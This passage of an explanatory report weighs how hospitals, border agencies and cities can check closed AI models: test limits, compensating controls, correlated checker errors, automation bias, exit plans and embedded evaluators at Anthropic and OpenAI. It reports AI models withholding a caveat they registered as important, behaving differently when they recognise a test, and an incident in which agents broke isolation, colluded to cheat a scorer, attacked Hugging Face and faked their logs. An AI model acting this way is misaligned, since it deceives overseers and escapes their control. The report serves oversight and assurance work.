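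Internal methods have nevertheless found things that outputs would not show. When Anthropic examined transcripts, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model's activations indicated that a caveat was important, yet the model left it out of its answer. Monitoring had already flagged all of these transcripts as concerning, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. A similar finding about discharge summaries would matter to the hospital because better record-keeping might help a model that cannot find an allergy, but not one that finds it and leaves it out. Anthropic also acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments, even with all the access that it denies its customers.

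The table sorts some properties that the hospital, the border agency and their overseers might want to check. It assumes that they can collect enough outputs.

| Can outputs settle it? | Property | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | How often discharge drafts contain harmful omissions | The 3/n bound applies if clinicians mark real drafts reliably |
| Yes | Whether travellers of one nationality receive higher average scores | The difference consists entirely of outputs |
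| Partly | Whether the model has a hidden objective | Questioning exposes some objectives, but finding none proves little |
| Partly | Whether a false statement is a lie | The text gives clues, but detectors do badly on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Partly | Whether the supplier answers an auditor's queries honestly | Yes-or-no answers give no clue on their own, but the auditor can compare them with those an ordinary customer receives |
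| Partly | Whether the model will place orders safely on a real ward | It may recognise a simulated ward and behave differently |
| No | Whether a low score reflects inability or deliberate underperformance | A capable model can imitate a weaker one |
| No | Whether the system contains a fault with a secret trigger | A tester would have to guess the trigger |
| No | How the supplier trained and tested the system | The evidence is in the supplier's records and with its staff |

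## What can safeguards around the system guarantee?

Testing cannot show the hospital whether its model has a fault with a secret trigger, but the hospital can limit the damage such a fault would do. If the model has no permission to order medicines, the hospital does not need to know whether it would order a fatal dose. Other safeguards, such as a second model that reads every draft, help only when they detect a mistake. Either kind can serve as a compensating control for the missing inspection right if it is good enough. The payment card industry has detailed rules for judging whether a compensating control is adequate.

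### Rules from the payment card industry

Businesses that handle card payments must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). A business may use a compensating control if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, defend about as well against the same risk, and go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. It must also address any extra risk created by not meeting the requirement as written. It cannot make up for something the business failed to do in the past.

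In one of the standard's examples, administrators' passwords cross a network unencrypted. A business cannot compensate by making the passwords more complex, because an eavesdropper can read a complex password as easily as a simple one, and the standard already requires complex passwords.

A hospital doesn't have to apply these rules to an AI model, but they transfer well. The supplier's refusal would count as the constraint if the hospital had asked for an inspection and kept the answer. O'Connor and Bloomfield, in *All About INFI*, a presentation for the council, rule out business convenience and poor planning as reasons, so a hospital that signed its contract without raising the question of inspection would not qualify. A hospital also could not count its physicians' review of each draft as a substitute for inspection, because it would require that review even if it had inspected the model.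 For the same reason, a pharmacist's check of the model's orders would not count if the pharmacy already checks every order.

"A similar level of defense" is the hardest criterion to apply. An inspection can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, which a safeguard around the system cannot do. The hospital should list the harms that an inspection would have helped prevent and look for a safeguard against each. If the board worried about fatal doses, a strict dose limit may protect patients better than an inspection would. Controls on the model's output won't help if the worry was what the supplier does with patient records, but removing names before sending the records might.

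An assessor must review every compensating control each year. In June 2026, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* repeated that an assessor who helped design a control cannot also assess it. Likewise, the hospital's software team should not be the only people who tell the board that their own dose limit works.

### Limits and checks

A *limit* is a safeguard that holds whatever the AI system does, while a *check* works only when it detects bad behaviour. The card standard uses both in its example of a flaw that the vendor has not yet patched. The business sets limits by isolating the affected part of its network and restricting which devices can reach it, and adds a check by monitoring the traffic for attacks.

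The hospital could let the model order only blood tests from a fixed list, up to $2,000 a day. However badly the model behaved, it could waste at most $730,000 a year and could not order medicine at all. The board would not need to test the model 3 million times to show that fatal orders are rarer than one in a million. The limit would still hold if the model were updated, contained a backdoor or recognised when it was being tested.

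The limit works only if the hospital's own software enforces it and the model has no other route to the pharmacy, such as a physician's login. But the hospital can inspect its own software and accounts, even though it cannot inspect the model.

Limits rule out only the harms that someone can define in advance. An ordinary dose of penicillin is within any dose limit and can still kill an allergic patient. Every limit also makes the system less useful. A delay before an irreversible act reduces usefulness less, but it helps only if someone notices the problem in time for staff to cancel.

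The border agency could forbid officers to refuse entry because of a score alone, and cap the extra questioning at 30 minutes. These rules limit the harm to a traveller whose score is wrongly high. They do not help the agency find a smuggler whose score is wrongly low, which it can do only through a check such as questioning some travellers at random.

Omissions are also hard to prevent, because withdrawing a model's permissions doesn't stop it from leaving something out. The hospital can sometimes give the task to ordinary software instead. If that software copies the allergy list from the patient's record into every letter, the model can't omit an allergy on that list, though it can still omit one that appears only in a scanned letter.

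The hospital needs a check for the remaining omissions. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a harmful omission, or 200 a year. A checker that catches 95% of them would miss 10, which is within the board's tolerance of 20, but one that shares the model's blind spots and catches only 70% would miss 60. The board's claim now depends on estimates of both the model's failure rate and the checker's catch rate, and an error in either could make it false.

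The true failure rate could be much higher than one in 1,000. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospitals, describes a pilot study in which 5.3% of 356 AI-written consultation notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. At that rate the hospital would have 10,600 dangerous drafts a year, and even the better checker would miss 530.

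### How engineers use parts they have not examined

Makers of medical devices often build on software whose origins they cannot check. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this *software of unknown provenance*. The term covers ready-made software not written for the device and older software without adequate development records. The device maker must specify what it needs from the component and record the exact version. If a failure could be dangerous, it must also review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes.

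When the maker classifies its software by the harm it could do, it must assume that the software will fail. Only safeguards outside the software can lower the class. For example, if faulty software in an infusion pump could deliver a fatal dose, the maker might add a separate mechanism that restricts the flow. Such a limit suits a closed AI model because it requires no estimate of how often the model fails. The rule about versions suits a closed model less well, because the version number means little if the supplier changes a hosted model without notice.

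The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s, lets an unverified component control a machine. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have verified serves as a backup and a monitor watches the machine's state. The monitor switches control to the simple controller before the complex controller's commands can take the machine to a state from which the simple one could not recover. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

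The engineers can have this guarantee without knowing anything about the complex controller, provided they have a correct description of the machine, reliable sensors, and a simple controller that can recover. The hospital could build something similar for medicines. Ordinary software would calculate the highest safe dose from the patient's weight, kidney function and allergies, and send any order above it to a pharmacist.

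It cannot do the same for discharge letters. Nobody has a simple, verified program that recognises a complete letter, and the only trusted fallback is having a physician write the letter.

### Do two systems fail together?

When engineers cannot verify one component, they often add a second and hope that the two will not fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 programmers at two universities. Each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, without contact with the others. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

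Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs shared the same geometrical mistake, across different agents and programming languages. They calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

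Redundancy still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed 131 times. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs, the worst of which failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three failed 419 times, about as often as many single programs with the common mistake.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, so better models may not be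 more independent as checkers.

Adding more models does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and measured how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the models might do better on a plainer question, such as whether a letter mentions a medicine.

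For two systems, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both fail as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If one system fails 10% of the time and the other 5%, both fail at once 0.5% of the time when their failures are independent, and up to 5% of the time when they are not.

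The hospital's numbers are much more sensitive to correlation than that. The model has a 0.001 chance (p₁) of a harmful omission, and the checker has a 0.05 chance (p₂) of missing an omission in a typical record. With no correlation, 10 harmful omissions a year get past both. A correlation of less than 0.04 is enough to raise that to 60. When failures are rare, almost any tendency for the model and the checker to fail on the same records will exceed the board's limit.

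A checker's score on planted mistakes can therefore mislead. Suppose the hospital deletes random items from good summaries and the checker notices 95% of the deletions. It may still catch fewer of the model's own omissions, so the hospital should measure the catch rate on those. To be 95% confident that the checker catches at least 90% of them, the hospital needs to see it catch 29 in a row. If one draft in 1,000 has an omission, clinicians would have to mark about 29,000 drafts to find 29, nearly as many as they would need to test the model itself against the board's limit.

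Buying the checker from another developer is sensible, but the benefit is modest. When Gorbett and colleagues used readings of models' activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of reading the activations showed no improvement.

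Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them. One review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%, still missing more than two in five. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than this mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one.

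*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) likewise found that all twelve of its models gained more from being paired with a different model than with copies of themselves. Yet the strongest pair had a reliability of 0.97, while the better model in that pair reached 0.98 alone.

A hospital can choose models that write differently from one another, which is more careful than choosing by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this difference using file compression, which requires only the models' outputs. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

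*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that a checker that reads the builder's reasoning can adopt the builder's misunderstanding. To reduce this risk, the hospital could have the checker use only the patient's record to list what the letter should contain before it sees the draft.

Contradictions also expose some shared errors without a clinician's help. The hospital could ask two models whether a letter mentions every medicine in the record and, separately, whether it leaves one out. If both models answer yes to both questions, each must be wrong on one of them. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' answers showed up this way. The rest were consistent, so this check could not distinguish them from correct answers.

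The border agency might want to check the foreign scores against a model of its own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. But the same applies to smuggling, which is unlikely for any given traveller, so two low scores would be less reassuring than the agency might think.

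### How well do people check?

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If the hospital's physicians did no better, about 133 of the 200 harmful omissions a year would reach patients.

People also defer to a machine that has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

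Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, all the physicians could ignore the advice, but those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnosis, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct ones.

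These experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would see. If 500 physicians shared the hospital's letters, each would sign 400 a year and meet a harmful omission about once every two and a half years. People struggle to stay alert for something that rare. Airports have the same problem, so they insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners attentive and to measure how many they catch. The hospital could plant omissions of the kinds its model makes, and restore the missing items before the letters go out.

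Human review works for some tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human correction cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person correcting dictation can compare the text with what the speaker said. Omissions may be harder to spot, according to the same paper.

Some regulators now put less weight on human reviewers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider keeping overall accountability more important. For the hospital, that could mean naming an executive who is responsible for the number of harmful letters, even if a physician signed each one.

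### When judging is as hard as doing

To check whether a discharge letter is complete, a physician has to read the record, which is most of the work of writing the letter. If a careful check takes ten minutes, 200,000 checks take about 33,000 hours, more than three times the 10,000 hours that the drafts save, so the hospital can't carefully review every letter and still save time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so review is weakest for the letters that are hardest to check.

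The hospital could reserve careful checks for the riskiest tenth of its patients, which would take about 3,300 hours, and accept weaker protection for the others. It could also give the model work that is quick to check, such as choosing doses. A pharmacist can compare a dose with a table in seconds, even if the dose was hard to choose.

Border officers are less able than the physicians to judge a score, because they do not have the data behind it. An officer can only guess whether to accept or overrule a score of 80, so requiring an officer to approve each score would add no information.

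### Records and a way out

The hospital should keep its own copy of every record it sends, every draft it receives and every change a physician makes, with the time and the model's stated version. These logs should be stored where neither the supplier nor the model can alter them. If a patient is injured, the hospital can then use them to find other patients whom the same fault may have affected, without asking the supplier. The PCI Security Standards Council says that finding the cause of a security breach without corroborating records is "very difficult, if not impossible". The logs do not prevent the first injury, and they show only the system's inputs and outputs.

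Once the hospital has found a fault, it has to stop using the model. Suppose an update causes a harmful omission in one draft in 100. At about 550 drafts a day, the hospital would produce five or six dangerous letters each day until it reacted, so a plan that works within an hour is far better than one that needs three weeks of meetings. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights argues that someone must already have the authority to shut a model off when an incident begins.

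Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April and asked where their institution was least prepared for an AI incident. About 38% chose reporting the failure to regulators, and 34% chose the "kill switch", the procedure for shutting a model down. The survey does not support the headline of Crosman's (2026) article about it, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, because each respondent named the weakest of four areas, and a bank's weakest area may still be adequate. On other questions, 21% named the lack of an exit strategy as the dependency that creates the most systemic risk, and 34% named excessive trust in AI output as the greatest human risk.

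The hospital can find out whether its exit plan works only by rehearsing it. It could switch the model off for one day every few months and have physicians write all the letters. If each letter takes three minutes longer, the hospital needs about 27 extra physician hours that day. It may also discover that newer physicians have never written a letter unaided, or that the records software cannot open a blank form. A rehearsed exit protects the hospital equally well if the supplier raises its price or a foreign government cuts off the service.

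### Systems beyond the organisation's reach

All these safeguards require the dependent organisation to be able to intervene between the AI system and the harm, which the city cannot do. The platform runs its ranking system on its own servers and shows the results on its own screens, so the city cannot restrict the system's permissions, delay its decisions or review them before residents see the result. If the platform shows a false rumour about a dam above the real flood warning, the city cannot switch the ranking system off, and closing its own account would only remove the warning.

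The city can add other channels, but these can also fail together. Suppose 60% of residents see a warning posted on the platform and 80% receive it by text message. If the two are independent, 8% of residents will miss both, but that rises to 20% if everyone who misses the text also misses the post. A flood that cuts power to the mobile masts could stop both at once, so the city would do better to add sirens with their own batteries than a second social media account.

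## How much does limited, supervised access add?

A supplier that refuses a customer's inspectors may still admit a few outsiders it chooses. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began using *embedded evaluation*, in which outside evaluators work inside the supplier's offices and systems. These evaluators can read records that customers never see, but the supplier supervises them and can delete parts of what they write, so the public learns less than the evaluators do.

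### Two scales

Charnock and colleagues sort outside evaluations into three access levels, according to how much of the model evaluators can access and how much information they receive. At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information. They can report any dangerous abilities they find, but finding none gives only basic assurance. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit a minor update to an existing model.

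AL2 adds substantial information and *grey-box access*, a limited view of the model's internals, such as word probabilities or some activations. Evaluators can then aim their tests at likely weaknesses and be more confident when they report that a model lacks an ability. At AL3 they have white-box access, can retrain the model to find out what it can do, and receive comprehensive information about it. Risk assessments at this level are likely to be the most accurate, which matters most when a supplier will use the results to decide whether to release a model.

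The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases, in order, to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a supplier could give evaluators black-box access and very little information and still call it best practice.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues measure how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can describe how that system performed, assuming the company's information is true. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole, so they can also judge whether it follows its own safety rules. At AAL-3, they take still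 less on trust. They could rule out serious deception only at AAL-4, where checking is continuous.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a baseline for all developers of advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

An evaluation can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An evaluator who has a model's weights may still have to take the company's word that its product uses those weights. Another evaluator might never see the weights but learn from staff interviews that the company ignores its own incident reports.

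The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. One of them, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". A narrow evaluation can therefore meet this condition with limited access, provided it draws conclusions only about the characteristics it assessed.

### What the companies and evaluators agreed

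In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and the company also promised them "editorial independence".

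In the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October. They feared that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another.

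Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms.

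| Evaluator and host | What the evaluators examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, using its internal tools | Six people; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
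| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; public report, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

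Apart from METR's work at Anthropic, these arrangements give much narrower access than an employee has. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Conversations are restricted too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees matter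 because "they help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who can only request particular documents has to know that they exist. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. METR's standard policy is likewise to take free computing credits but no fee. Goodfire's role is different, according to Mowshowitz, who compares it to contract work for OpenAI.

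If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. It oversees OpenAI independently of management, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, and the agreement provides for no outside arbiter.

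The strictest limit on publication applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one but cannot publish any results about it. If that model behaved far worse than the released ones, the committee would know but the public would not. This limit matters for the risk that prompted these programmes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

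### Why suppliers redact, and what readers lose

Suppliers have a reasonable case for redaction. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. The public learns more if trusted outsiders study this information and publish their reasoned conclusions than if all of it stays secret. Publishing a weakness before it is fixed could also help attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for fixes before findings are published. But the hospital may then use a faulty model for weeks while others know about the fault.

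A supplier can also partly justify choosing its own evaluators. A person who can read unreleased models' reasoning could do great damage by leaking it, and few people have the skills to evaluate such models. Anthropic adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. But a supplier could also pick lenient evaluators. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

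A source told Reuters that the information a supplier most wants to protect can overlap with what readers need, which leads to arguments and redactions. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI addresses part of this problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

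Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the company's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has a similar right, and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Such a right can help outsiders a great deal. Suppose evaluators would find a serious fault 80% of the time if there were one, and would never report a fault that does not exist. If they publish freely, a safe system always gets a clean report and a faulty one gets a clean report 20% of the time, so a clean report is five times as likely if the system is safe as if it is faulty.

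If the supplier could delete findings without trace, and did so half the time, a faulty system would get a clean report 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and the ratio would drop to about 1.7. If the evaluators can announce that deletions affected their conclusions, readers can set those reports aside. As long as reports on safe systems seldom need such a notice, a clean report without one is again about five times as likely to describe a safe system as a faulty one.

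A redaction notice gives an overseer a reason to ask what is missing, but it does not prove that a fault exists, because honest suppliers redact important evidence too.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The most detailed public result of supervised access so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

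Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They and the company had agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how far the agents had penetrated other systems, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were.

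The researchers' visit was originally meant to last two days. They worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search would tend to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the board. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", a central term they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

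No customer could have discovered what the researchers found by testing the finished model. The agents' private reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where the record showed the agent running one command when it had run another. The fakes they found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. An evaluator with access to a supplier's logs therefore needs to ask whether an AI system could have altered them.

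The researchers could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They had to use AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. This work took about $400,000 of free computing credits, so a hospital that won the same access could not have afforded the same analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, while the public one could quote only 30 and had to paraphrase others. METR judged that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting decisions, but it stood by its substantive claims.

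The report is strong evidence about how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but it provides almost none about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI itself says that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before it had a team in the company's offices. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. The public could then learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were fair, even though it could not see what had been removed. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

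In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the new employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

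The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also had access to one unredacted document, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even this light access corrected an overly favorable impression.

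METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders could have measured some of the improvement in released models, but they could hardly have found its cause.

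On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced this decision, but no public evidence shows how much.

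Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation.

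This assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, because METR used extensive non-public data and examined how the company works. It was still far from AAL-4, because METR could not rule out deception by Anthropic.

The public versions of such reports may also leave out comparisons that customers want. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from an earlier exercise with four companies, and in it METR tried not to invite comparisons of their abilities or safety. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would have found those comparisons useful.

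### Huawei's code and the equipment in the network

Britain had already spent years examining Huawei, a Chinese supplier it did not fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Oxfordshire in 2010 to inspect the company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the centre's staff had British security clearance and could read the company's *source code*, the instructions its programmers had written. From 2014 a board led by the government's cyber security experts supervised the centre's work.

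In 2018 the board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. It repeated this judgement in 2019, after the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators in a year. In one product the inspectors found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, in four different versions. Fixing a flaw in one copy could leave the others exposed. British officials blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

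Inspection succeeded in exposing problems that outside tests would probably have missed. The board became less confident in the supplier because it had learned more about the products.

The inspectors also had difficulty confirming that a network ran the code they had inspected. Telephone equipment runs a *binary*, a file that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The obvious check is to compile the inspected code again and compare the result with the installed binary. If the two files match exactly, the inspection applies to the equipment.

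This comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same binary. Often it does not, because compilers may insert the date, the names of folders on the programmer's computer or parts of other software. Two binaries built from the same code can then differ in thousands of places, and an inspector cannot easily distinguish these harmless differences from a hidden change. Huawei's process for building software was too disorderly to give repeatable results. By 2019, after joint work on four products, the centre could exactly rebuild a version of one of them, but no British operator had yet installed that version.

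The assurance also depended on Huawei continuing to make the same kind of product. In 2020 new American sanctions threatened its supply of chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it could not be confident of managing the risks of equipment redesigned with other components, and the 5G ban followed.

Matching is easier for AI models in one respect, because an evaluator can compute a short digital fingerprint of a weights file, and any later change to the file will change the fingerprint. It is harder in another, because the hospital's model runs on the supplier's servers, and the hospital cannot check which file is loaded unless the supplier offers a technical way to prove it. The prompt, filters and routing software also affect each discharge summary. The routing error that degraded Claude in August 2025 left the weights unchanged, so an inspector who checked only the weights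 would have missed it.

### What a reader of the public report can conclude

None of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI is studying discharge letters. If the hospital's supplier published a favourable embedded evaluation, the board would know no more about how often the model leaves out an allergy, and would still need its 30,000 clean drafts.

But such an evaluation could make those drafts more informative. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had a 30% chance of recognising a test and behaving well, so a safe model was only about three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Suppose embedded evaluators examined the model's reasoning and activations, and their report persuaded the board to lower its estimate of that chance to 10%. An unsafe model would then pass 14.5% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), and a safe model would be about seven times as likely to pass. The benefit would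 be greatest for orders, which the hospital has to test in simulation.

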